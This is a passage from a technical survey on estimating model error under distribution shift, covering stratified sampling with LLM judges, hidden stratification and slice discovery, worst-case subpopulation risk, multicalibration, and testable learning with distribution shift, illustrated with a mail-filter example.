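Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction within each stratum, using a separate λ for each, and sum the results using the deployment weights. This suits a judge that is reliable on factual questions but not on open-ended ones. They allocate human ratings among the strata by Neyman's rule, based on the spread of the difference between the human rating and λ times the automatic one. They estimate that spread from the judge's confidence and treat the weights as known.

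Experiments on three datasets tested the method with ten strata formed from the judge's ratings. On Seahorse, a collection of rated summaries, 300 human ratings gave a confidence interval about as narrow as 600 would have given without the judge or strata. On the other two datasets, one of answers with cited sources and one of galaxy photographs, the correction without strata made intervals 20% and 25% narrower than human ratings alone did, and adding strata increased these reductions to as much as 30% and 35%.

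These comparisons don't show how much the correction helps once the test set is stratified. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using datasets in which people had already rated every answer. They gave each method a quarter of the ratings and compared its estimate with the average of all the ratings. Without strata, the correction cut the mean squared error by 5% to 38% on three datasets of human preferences. When they divided the answers into ten strata by the judge's score and sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%. Strata and corrections apparently draw on much the same information. Fogliato and colleagues had already found that a correction barely changed the accuracy of estimates from stratified samples.

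Allocation made a larger difference, sometimes reducing the error and sometimes increasing it. Liu, Zou and colleagues used the judge's confidence to guess the spread within each stratum and allocated labels accordingly for 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the squared error for 13 of them, by up to 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one. For that system, the judge rated every answer in the top stratum as almost certainly correct, so the rule cut that stratum's share from 25 labels to five, although people had rejected 23% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 cases, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

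Another method, from *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds such caution into the allocation rule. A smaller model answers each benchmark question ten times, and the method uses the disagreement among its answers to form strata and guess their spreads. It then adds 0.75 to every guess. Because a guess can never exceed 0.5, no stratum gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling. On one of them, its squared error averaged 84% of simple random sampling's, compared with 91% for proportional allocation and 83% for Neyman allocation with the true spreads. With 100 labels, it appeared to beat Neyman allocation with the true spreads by five points, so differences of a few points at a single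 budget are probably noise.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata and a weighted average of the human ratings. The number of strata should depend on the labeling budget, although Fogliato and colleagues had advised using as many as possible. In one case with 100 labels, dividing each of four task types into ten score ranges left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and five ranges per type worked better.

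The same rule for dividing labels also applies to randomised experiments in which people can rate only some of the outcomes. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation is the best way to divide the ratings within each arm of such an experiment.

### Choosing between two models

A provider comparing two filters should test both on the same messages. Suppose filter A is wrong on 2.2% of messages, filter B on 2.0%, and both on 1.6%. They differ on 1% of messages, so with a simple random sample of 1,000, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of 0.32 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 for each filter, it would be 0.64 points. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible. Even with pairing, he calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two language models takes about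 970 independent questions under plausible assumptions.

The best allocation changes too, since labels are now most useful where the filters disagree in unpredictable ways. A stratum where both make the same mistakes contributes nothing to the difference, however high its error rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that designs that estimated each system's performance more accurately did not always pick the best system more often. When they used pilot ratings both to set the allocation and to calculate the result, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

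A team may also want to stop labelling as soon as it has enough evidence to decide on a model update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats this as a series of bets, in which evidence builds up faster when the team can safely bet more. A team using Neyman allocation may rarely label the prompts that most limit the bet size, so it can take longer than necessary to decide, even though this design gives the smallest standard error.

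## How are the strata chosen, and what if they are the wrong ones?

The mail provider could divide its messages by sender and link because it already recorded both. It could also have divided them by language, length or time of arrival, and the formulas for stratified testing would still work. The effect of a poor choice depends on where the labelled messages come from. If the provider draws them at random from current mail within each stratum, its estimate of the deployment error is right on average for any partition, though a useless partition doesn't make it more precise. If the provider reweights an older test set, a poor partition can make the estimate wrong, and more labels won't fix it.

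### A shift inside a stratum

Suppose the provider uses two strata, messages with a link and messages without. It doesn't know that some links are shortened, which hides their destination, or that the filter does badly on messages that contain them. The figures are invented.

| Kind of message | Share of test set | Share of deployment | Filter's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 70% | 50% | 1% |
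| Ordinary link | 27% | 30% | 1% |
| Shortened link | 3% | 20% | 31% |

In the test set, the filter is wrong on 4% of messages with a link, 1% of messages without one, and 1.9% of all messages. Half of deployment messages have a link, so reweighting the two strata gives an estimated error of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%. The true deployment error is 7.0%, because reweighting corrects for the growth in links but not for the change in the kind of link. If shortened links had been a separate stratum, the reweighted estimate would have been exactly 7.0%.

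The earlier ratio bound applies inside each stratum. Let p_h be the error in stratum h on the test set, W_h the stratum's share of deployment, and r_h the largest factor by which any input has become more common relative to the rest of its stratum. Then

D(B) ≤ Σ W_h r_h p_h.

Shortened links grew from 10% to 40% of messages with a link, so r is 4 for that stratum. If nothing changed among messages without a link, r is 1 there and the bound is 8.5%. But a provider that has never noticed shortened links cannot know that r is 4.

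Finer strata usually bring r closer to 1, but each one contains less data. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,024 cells, so a test set of 1,000 messages averages less than one message per cell. The provider therefore has to find the few divisions that matter.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

The simplest partitions use attributes already on file, such as a patient's age or hospital. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always follow these attributes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) called this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "lung cancer" contains several visibly different diseases, and a good average can hide poor results on one of them.

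Their best-known case is the chest-tube shortcut described earlier. A chest X-ray model of a published type had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting collapsed lungs. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it.) A radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest tube, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a tube was present. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the test cases had a tube, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, rather than untreated patients, whose collapsed lungs can be fatal.

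Another model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The last figure is imprecise because it depends on about four missed cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues nevertheless report that the difference is statistically significant.

Both findings required a specialist's time. A radiologist who lists the subclasses in advance can only list those that come to mind, and one who looks through the errors may miss a rare pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried k-means, a standard clustering method, on the numbers the chest model computes just before its final answer. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error one. The same method found nothing useful on X-rays of limbs. The model did poorly on degenerative joint disease, but the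 disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

### How a slice-discovery method works

A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, and slice discovery is an automatic search for slices where a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice's average loss to exceed the overall average by a set margin, and the slice to be as coherent as possible so that people can interpret it. The search needs labelled examples that the model has not trained on, because deep networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly.

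When the inputs are rows in a table, a program can search combinations of recorded attributes or grow a decision tree that predicts the model's mistakes. The influence-based trees of the 2023 lifter instead split where the frequency of inputs changes, so a model's error can still vary widely within a leaf. Images and sound have no such attributes, so methods for them group inputs by learned representations, which are lists of numbers a neural network computes from each input.

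Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave a method of this kind:

1. Run each labelled image through CLIP, which gives images and phrases with similar meanings similar positions in one space.
2. Assume that the images come from k groups. Each group has a share of the data, a bell-shaped cloud of positions, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the classifier's predictions.
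3. Calculate how probable it is that each image belongs to each group, re-estimate the groups from those probabilities, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
4. Describe each group with the phrase that best matches its average position, after subtracting the average position of its most common class.

In step 3, the probability that an image belongs to group j is proportional to

share_j × density_j(position) × (P_j(label) × P_j(prediction))^γ.

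Suppose a classifier mistakes empty skies for birds. Groups A and B have equal shares, and an image fits the positions of both equally well. In each group, 90% of images contain no bird, but the classifier predicts a bird for 90% of group A and 10% of group B. If the image contains no bird and the classifier predicts one, then with γ = 1, multiplying the label and prediction probabilities gives 0.81 for A and 0.09 for B, so the image belongs to A with probability 90%. With γ = 0, only position counts, and the probability is 50%. Raising γ therefore makes the grouping depend more on the type of mistake and less on appearance.

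The groups are awkward to use as strata because the formula that sorts inputs into them uses the correct label. To weight a stratum, a team has to count how many deployment inputs fall in it, and those inputs are unlabelled. The team could leave the label out of the formula when sorting them, but the groups would then be less distinct.

The choice of representation matters too. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a problem with clustering a classifier's own representations. Training teaches the network to ignore nuisance variables, such as details of how a machine took the image, but those variables may cause the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found evidence for this on natural photos, where the classifier's own representations did almost 15 percentage points worse than CLIP's at recovering failing groups. The gap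 was much smaller when the failures came from a shortcut, probably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, has to represent it.

### How often the searches succeed

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photos, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a classifier that did badly on a known group. Domino identified the group in 36% of them, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. The researchers warned that a tool like theirs could give people a false sense of security, and that users should still run standard evaluations on representative test sets.

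Later methods have done better in some settings. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on four image datasets, each with two known failing groups, and matched each group to the discovered slice that fitted it best. The first figure in each table cell is the share of the slice's ten most typical images that belonged to the true group, and the second is the same share for the whole slice.

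| Method | Birds on land or water | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 5%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 12%, 13% | 5%, 5% |
| Spotlight | 5%, 5% | 25%, 10% | 7%, 11% | 0%, 1% |
| GEORGE | 34%, 15% | 55%, 20% | 64%, 26% | 33%, 23% |
| HiBug2 | 25%, 25% | 60%, 58% | 40%, 34% | 55%, 55% |
| Domino | 53%, 5% | 61%, 49% | 75%, 58% | 44%, 14% |
| CB-SLICE | 83%, 76% | 84%, 66% | 91%, 86% | 100%, 95% |

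The second figures matter more for testing. On the bird photos, about half of the ten images Domino would show an engineer came from the failing group, which may be enough to spot the problem. But 95% of the slice came from outside that group, so the engineer could learn almost nothing about the group's error rate from the slice's error rate.

CB-SLICE's results are not directly comparable with the other rows, which are for ordinary networks, because it works only on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as "water background", and then derive the label from them. On all four datasets, the list of concepts included the attribute that defined the failing groups. The results therefore show that the method can identify the responsible attribute when it is on the list, but not whether it can find one that is missing. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that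 it may do worse when the concepts are incomplete. CB-SLICE also forms slices only from mistakes, so a team would have to sort the images the model classified correctly into the same slices before calculating error rates.

### The worst of a thousand slices

A search can also find groups whose error looks high only by chance. Suppose the filter's true error is exactly 5% everywhere, and the provider checks 1,000 slices of 100 messages each. The number of mistakes in each slice follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a 0.15% chance of 13 or more. If the slices don't overlap, the highest of the 1,000 measured error rates is 13.3% on average, and it reaches at least 12% in more than 98% of searches. The provider would therefore almost always find a slice with a measured error more than twice the overall rate, even though every slice has the same true error. Real searches can be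 much larger. With 50 yes/no attributes, about 162,000 slices fix one, two or three of them, though these slices overlap heavily.

The provider can remedy this by labeling 100 new messages from the worst slice. It should expect five mistakes, because the new messages played no part in choosing the slice. It can also test the 20 worst slices, with 100 new messages from each. If it accepts only slices with at least 13 mistakes, the chance of accepting any false one is at most 2.9%. A slice with a true error of 15% would pass about three times in four.

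*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) builds this check into an audit method called JANUS. For each property in a fixed list of yes/no properties of test questions, JANUS compares the model's error rates on questions with and without it. It then shuffles the yes/no values at random to see how large a difference can arise by chance. It keeps the properties whose differences are larger than chance would typically produce and tests them on questions it had set aside. A property passes if the difference on those questions has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

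One test of JANUS used 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. The difference was 67 percentage points on the questions used for the search and 48 on those set aside. On samples from two public benchmarks, the existing search tool SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed no pattern among the properties it tested.

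That is weak evidence that the benchmarks contain no failing groups, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the three audits, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points only 4% to 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs. Its shuffled properties also did not improve on older statistical methods. When Repantis and colleagues used one benchmark's settings and removed every real pattern, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, did so in 1.4% of runs when combined with the same check on held-out questions.

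### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A team can avoid committing to one partition by estimating the highest error in any group above a certain size. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) choose a set of attributes Z, which can be continuous, and a minimum share α. Their measure, W_α, is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that is defined by Z and makes up at least a share α of the data.

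W_α is the average of the expected loss given Z over the share α of the data where that expected loss is highest. Finance uses the same quantity, called conditional value at risk, to measure large losses. W_α also refines the ratio bound, since no input can be more than 1/α times as common in a subpopulation of share α as in the full data.

The table applies this to the previous section's three strata: known senders (90% of the mail, 1% error), strangers without a link (9% of the mail, 10% error) and strangers with a link (1% of the mail, 40% error). It shows W_α when Z is the stratum and when Z is the whole message, which determines whether the filter is wrong.

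| Minimum share α | Z is the stratum | Z is the whole message |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 7% | 11% |
| 10% | 13% | 22% |
| 5% | 16% | 44% |
| 1% | 40% | 100% |

At α = 5%, the worst subpopulation under the three strata contains all the strangers' messages with a link and four ninths of those without one. When Z is the whole message, the worst subpopulation contains as many of the filter's mistakes as fit, and W_α equals the ratio bound of 2.2%/α, capped at 100%.

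A team that doesn't want to choose α can instead set the highest acceptable error and calculate the smallest α that keeps the error within that limit. With the three strata and a 10% limit, α is 13.3%, so every subpopulation that makes up at least 13.3% of the mail has an error of 10% or less.

The expected loss for each value of Z is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate W_α in two stages. They use one part of the labelled data to fit a model that predicts the loss from Z. On the rest, they average the predicted loss over the share α of inputs where it is highest, then add the average amount by which the actual losses on those inputs exceed the predictions. The result is roughly the actual average loss on those inputs. As with slices, they use separate data to choose the group and to measure its loss. They then swap the two parts, repeat the procedure, and average the results.

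If the fitted model ranks the inputs badly, it will pick a group that is not the worst, and the estimate will tend to be too low. Li and colleagues' error bounds therefore include the prediction error of the fitted model. The bounds are also proportional to 1/α, because a small subpopulation contains few labelled inputs.

One test of W_α used four satellite-image classifiers with accuracies of 59% to 61% on images from up to 2013. A network trained with a penalty meant to make it robust had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP had the best W_α. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model had an accuracy of 56%, against 51% to 53% for the others. On the images from Africa, its accuracy was 38%, against 31% to 33%. W_α was calculated from the older images only, so here it helped identify in advance the model that would do best on later ones, though four models are a small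 sample. In another test, with models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the loss on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

The evaluator still has to choose Z. Too few attributes can hide a shift inside a value of Z, as with the shortened links, and too many make the ratio bound a problem again. The group with the highest error also may not be the one to worry about. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable performance can differ between groups of patients. If half the images from one clinic are too blurred for anyone to read, that clinic may be the worst case for every model, while an avoidable 10% error elsewhere is overlooked.

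### Predictions that adapt to many shifts

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) studied how to estimate an average in a population that differs in unknown ways from the one with labelled data. A provider can apply their method to testing by building a function p(x) that predicts the probability that the filter is wrong on message x. The provider can then estimate the filter's deployment error by averaging p(x) over unlabelled deployment messages.

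Under covariate shift, the true deployment error minus this estimate is

E[w(X)(Y − p(X))],

where the average is over the test distribution and w is the density ratio between deployment and test. The provider doesn't know w when it builds p, so it makes this kind of average small for many possible functions at once. For a class of functions C and a tolerance t, Kim and colleagues call p multicalibrated if

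|E[c(X)(Y − p(X))]| ≤ t for every c in C.

Researchers often call this multiaccuracy and reserve "multicalibration" for a stronger condition. If w is in C, the estimate is off by at most t. If w is not in C but some c in C differs from w by d on average, the estimate is off by at most t + d, because |Y − p(X)| is at most 1.

The usual alternative is to fit a model of the density ratio for each new population, using its unlabelled inputs, and then reweight the labelled data. Kim and colleagues call p universally adaptable if, for any target population, its estimate is at most slightly worse than the estimate from the best-fitting reweighting model in a chosen class. Their main theorem is that multicalibration implies this property, so the provider can build p once and use it for many deployments.

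The algorithm, MCBoost, starts with any prediction function, searches C for a function that violates the condition, adjusts the predictions in the direction of that function, and repeats until it finds no violation. If the functions in C lie between −1 and 1, an adjustment of size t reduces the mean squared error of p by at least t², so MCBoost makes at most 1/t² adjustments.

In the example with shortened links, suppose p predicts a mistake with probability 1% for messages without a link and 4% for all messages with one. These predictions are right on average in both strata, but they give a deployment estimate of 2.5%, the same as reweighting does. If C includes a function that is 1 for shortened links and 0 otherwise, the average for that function is 0.03 × (31% − 4%), or 0.0081, and MCBoost corrects the error only if t is smaller than this. The density ratio is 0.71 for messages without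 a link, 1.11 for ordinary links and 6.67 for shortened ones. If C contains one such function for each of the three kinds, the deployment estimate can be off by up to 8.5t, so keeping it accurate to within one percentage point requires a t of about 0.0012.

The groups in C can overlap, so the provider can include 1,000 of them without cutting its data into tiny cells. But by the earlier calculation for 1,000 filters, it still needs about 53,000 labelled messages in each group to check them all to within one percentage point. Getting that many from a group that makes up 3% of the mail takes a random sample of about 1.8 million messages.

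*HappyMap* (2023) extends the guarantee to prediction and to measures of uncertainty in unseen populations, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) studies how far a function that is multicalibrated on the original data remains so after the shift. Both still need a class of functions C that describes the possible shifts well, so the evaluator has to choose C instead of a partition. If nobody thinks of shortened links, and no other function in C happens to pick them out, the estimate stays at 2.5%. Like reweighting, the method cannot account for messages that never occurred in the labelled data.

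## Can unlabelled deployment inputs show whether an earlier guarantee still holds?

The owner of the mail filter could have noticed a change without labelling any messages. Between the two years, the share of messages with an attachment rose from 13% to 43%, and the share the filter flagged fell from 32% to 2%. These changes don't prove that the filter got worse, since the fraudsters might have given up. A useful test has to identify which changes could raise the model's error.

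Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define what such a test should guarantee. An algorithm for testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the deployment or accepts it and outputs a model. Two conditions must each hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the model's error in deployment is at most ε.
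- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts.

Unlike the lifting algorithms, a TDS learner needs no labels from deployment. Its soundness guarantee has to hold for every deployment distribution. The assumptions are that the training inputs come from a known, simple distribution, such as the uniform one, and that some rule in a given class correctly labels all training and deployment inputs. Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects, but it allows one that rejects every shift, including harmless ones.

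Testing whether the inputs are still uniform would take about 2^(n/2) samples. A TDS learner can use far fewer because it only has to detect shifts that matter for one class of rules.

The mail example shows the simplest way to do this. Two conjunctions fit all of last year's mail: "link and unknown sender", and the same rule with "no attachment" added. They disagree only about messages with a link, an unknown sender and an attachment, which make up 30% of this year's mail. An owner who knows that the correct rule is a conjunction can be sure of the labels of the other 70%, but has to reject the deployment if ε is below 30%.

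Klivans and colleagues study linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Training data determine the boundary's direction up to a small angle, so only inputs near the boundary are in doubt, and their algorithm checks that few deployment inputs lie there. If the boundary does not have to pass through the origin, this method alone needs exponentially many examples.

### Comparing moments

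The more general method compares moments, which are averages of products of a few features. These products are the parities of the low-degree algorithm, so they all average zero on uniform inputs but need not do so in deployment. For a chosen degree k, the algorithm has two steps:

1. For every set of up to 2k features, average their product over the deployment inputs. Reject if any average is too far from its value under the training distribution.
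2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the labelled training examples by least squares, and output its sign.

The first step works because the squared difference between two degree-k polynomials is a polynomial of degree 2k, which is a weighted sum of these products. If the products have the same averages in training and deployment, two polynomials that are close on training inputs are also close on deployment inputs.

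However, the correct rule is usually not a low-degree polynomial, and being close to one on uniform inputs is not enough. For example, a rule might flag messages that meet 20 conditions. The constant polynomial 0 (never fraud) matches this rule on almost all uniform inputs, but, as with long DNF terms, a single template could make the rule flag a third of the mail, all of which the polynomial would miss.

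The proof therefore sandwiches the rule between two polynomials, one never above it and the other never below it. With 1 for fraud and 0 for fine, the lower polynomial can be the constant 0. The upper one can be 1 when the first ten conditions hold and 0 otherwise, which has degree 10. The mean squared gap between them on uniform inputs is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If the moments match, the first ten conditions also hold for about 0.1% of deployment inputs, so the full rule can't flag more than that. Mail in which one template made up a third of the messages would fail the test.

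For a general rule, the proof adds three gaps: from the rule to its lower polynomial, from that polynomial back to the rule on training inputs, and from the rule to the fitted polynomial. The sandwich bounds the first gap on any input, and the moments extend the bounds on the other two to deployment inputs. This loses a constant factor, so the theorem requires a mean squared gap of at most ε/100 to guarantee an error of ε.

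The table gives some of the results for n features. "Noisy" means that there may not be a rule in the class that fits the labels exactly. The guarantee in the noisy case is weaker than ε.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Labels | Cost of TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers through the origin | Gaussian | Noisy | Time polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| All linear classifiers | Gaussian | Exact | Time n^O(log 1/ε) |
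| All linear classifiers | Gaussian or uniform | Noisy | Time n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform | Noisy | Time n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform | Exact | At least 2^(0.04n) examples |

These requirements are high in practice. A decision tree with 1,000 leaves can be sandwiched between two polynomials by cutting the tree at depth k and labelling every cut branch −1 in one polynomial and +1 in the other. With ε = 5%, this needs k = 23, so the algorithm must check products of up to 46 features, and 100 features give about 3 × 10^29 such products. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to regression and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, under mild conditions on the training inputs.

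### A shift the test rejects and one it accepts

Suppose the training inputs are uniform over 100 features, each +1 or −1, and every deployment input has x₁ = +1. The average of x₁ is then 1 instead of 0, and a few dozen inputs are enough to detect the change. The algorithm rejects, and the guarantee no longer applies. A rejection is not evidence that the model is bad, since by the ratio bound this shift can at most double a model's error.

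Suppose the deployment inputs are uniform on a random half of all possible inputs, which no feasible sample can distinguish from the full set. The average of every product of features over this half is almost certainly within 2 × 10^−14 of zero, so the test passes. Passing is the right outcome for any class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials. The first ten conditions of the 20-condition rule still hold for about 0.1% of inputs, and polynomials that were close remain close. The total variation bound would have allowed the error to rise by 50 percentage points. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't depend on detecting that half of the inputs are missing.

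For monotone functions, an undetectable shift can be harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the deployment distribution draws from only 10^30 randomly chosen inputs. A monotone function restricts the labels of two inputs only if one of them has +1 everywhere the other does. The probability of this for two random inputs is about 10^−125, so almost certainly no two of the 10^30 are related, and a monotone function can label them in any pattern. Training examples are almost never related to them either, so the training labels carry no information about the labels in deployment. A billion deployment inputs would contain no repeats and would look uniform, so the algorithm has to accept, even though its model may do no better than a coin flip. Klivans and colleagues prove that the number of examples must be exponential in the number of features, n, although learning monotone functions without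 a shift takes only about 2^√n time, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

### Checking a model already in service

The moment algorithm trains a new model, but a provider that wants to keep its current model h can compare the training and deployment averages of h's output times products of a few features. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes such a test, from earlier work, that applies to any fixed model. If the averages match, then for every rule f in the class, h and f disagree at most slightly more often in deployment than in training.

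The mail rule shows why. With −1 for fraud, the correct rule is f = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂, and the error of h is (1 − average of f × h)/2. Substituting f gives

error = ½ − ¼(avg h + avg hx₁ + avg hx₂ − avg hx₁x₂).

If none of these four averages changes by more than Δ, neither does the error. The first average depends only on how much mail the filter flags, so the fall from 32% to 2% would already have failed the test.

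A provider that uses 100 features may know only that the correct rule is an AND of two of them. It then has to check 5,051 averages, one for each product of at most two features, including the empty product. About 980,000 unlabelled messages are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. If every estimate is within 0.005 of its value on uniform inputs, the deployment error is within one percentage point of the uniform error, even if h is a large neural network.

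A random sample of 18,445 labelled messages would measure the deployment error to the same precision without assuming anything about the correct rule. The unlabelled test needs 53 times as many messages, but nobody has to read them.

### Tolerating small shifts

Moment matching can reject a deployment that has barely changed. With 100 features, k = 2, coefficients of at most 1 and ε = 5%, each moment must match to within 5 × 10^−20 for the theorem to apply. Confirming this would take about 10^40 inputs, and the match would fail if copies of one template made up 0.1% of the mail.

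*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces this condition with a one-sided bound. The proof only requires certain squared polynomials, such as the squared sandwich gap, to stay small on average. It is therefore enough for the deployment average of every squared polynomial of degree k to be at most some fixed multiple of its training average. If the squared gap averages 0.01% in training and can grow at most 100-fold, it averages at most 1% in deployment.

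When a polynomial's average square grows too much, the algorithm removes the inputs responsible. In the template example, a message's score could be the number of features that agree with the template minus the number that don't. Uniform messages score around zero, with a standard deviation of 10, while copies score 100. Removing every message that scores above 50 deletes all the copies and fewer than one uniform message in a million. The algorithm doesn't need the template as input, because it finds the polynomial whose average square has grown most by solving an eigenvalue problem.

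For a parameter α between 0 and 1, the algorithm discards at most a fraction α × TV + ε/2 of the inputs from the training distribution, where TV is the total variation distance between training and deployment. The average of any squared polynomial over the remaining inputs is at most 200/α times its average over the training distribution. The resulting TDS learners accept any deployment distribution within a total variation distance of order ε from training, and their running times have the same form as those in the table.

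### Abstaining on single inputs

When only some deployment inputs are suspicious, rejecting those inputs is less drastic than rejecting the whole deployment. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the algorithm outputs a model and a selector that determines which inputs the model answers. The selector may reject at most a share ε of training inputs, and at most a share ε of all deployment inputs may receive a wrong answer.

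For the mail filter, the selector could send a person every message with all three features, the only messages on which the two conjunctions disagree. That would be 30% of this year's mail, and the filter would make no mistakes on the rest.

Goel and colleagues point out that a PQ learner abstains on at most a fraction TV + ε of deployment inputs, where TV is the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions. The density ratio can give a better bound. When every deployment input has x₁ = +1, the ratio is 2, so a selector that abstains on at most 5% of uniform inputs abstains on at most 10% of these. The moment test would reject all of them. But if the deployment and training distributions overlap little, the selector may abstain on almost every input.

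This approach works well for parities of an unknown set of features. If a new input is the feature-by-feature product of some training inputs, its correct label is the product of their labels. A selector can use linear algebra to find these inputs quickly, answer them, and abstain on the rest. Klivans and colleagues use a PQ algorithm for parities to show that parities can be TDS learned in polynomial time under any training distribution, provided the labels are exact.

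A PQ learner can always serve as a TDS learner. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the converse for algorithms that must work under every training distribution. When a TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m training inputs from a sample of deployment inputs. Some step in replacing one sample by the other, an input at a time, must account for at least 1/m of the difference, which gives a weak test for single inputs. The reduction uses such tests to divide the input space into regions and runs the learner again in each, until every region is of one of three kinds:

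- The TDS learner accepts, so its model answers there.
- Nearly all the inputs come from deployment, so the selector turns them away.
- Nearly all the inputs come from training, so few deployment inputs are affected and any answer will do.

Because of this equivalence, known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Without assumptions on the training distribution, TDS learning even linear classifiers is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues also showed that a learner can efficiently PQ learn linear classifiers under any training distribution if, before seeing the deployment inputs, it can query the correct label of any input it chooses.

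### Failures that hide in one direction

Some obstacles remain even if we assume the training inputs are Gaussian. Suppose a linear classifier flags only inputs more than five standard deviations out in some unknown direction. About one Gaussian input in 3.5 million is that far out, so 10,000 training examples will almost certainly all have the label "fine". A TDS learner has to make sure that few deployment inputs lie beyond the boundary before it outputs a model that always answers "fine".

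If 5% of the inputs lay five standard deviations from the mean in some direction, they would contribute 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 to the second moment in that direction. The second moment should be 1, so a test of second moments would detect them. A share of 1% could pass that test but not a test of fourth moments, since it would contribute 0.01 × 625 = 6.25 and the Gaussian value is 3. Detecting smaller shares requires still higher moments.

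Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, turn this into a lower bound. They construct inputs that are Gaussian in every direction but one, where the low moments match a Gaussian's exactly but a noticeable share of inputs lies far from the centre. The bound applies to statistical-query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages. Moment tests and many gradient methods work this way. Such an algorithm needs about n^(log 1/ε) time, up to smaller factors in the exponent, to TDS learn a single linear classifier, at least when n is small compared with 1/ε. This agrees with the second row of the table.

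The obstacle disappears for a single linear classifier if each label appears on at least a fraction ε of the training examples, because the training data then show where the boundary is. It remains for rules that combine two linear conditions with AND, because one condition can balance the labels while the other's boundary lies too far out for the training data to reveal. The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of conditions when all the boundaries pass through the origin and the labels are balanced.

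### When the labels change

So far, one rule has labelled both training and deployment inputs correctly. When no rule in the class does, the guarantee depends on

λ = the smallest value, over rules f in the class, of (training error of f + deployment error of f).

Suppose the frequencies in this year's mail stay the same, but the owner decides to count any attachment from a stranger as fraud, which changes the correct label for 2% of messages. Any model is wrong about each of these messages either before or after the decision, so λ is 2% if the class contains the old rule. The moment algorithm guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, which is 64% plus ε here. Once λ exceeds about 3%, this bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

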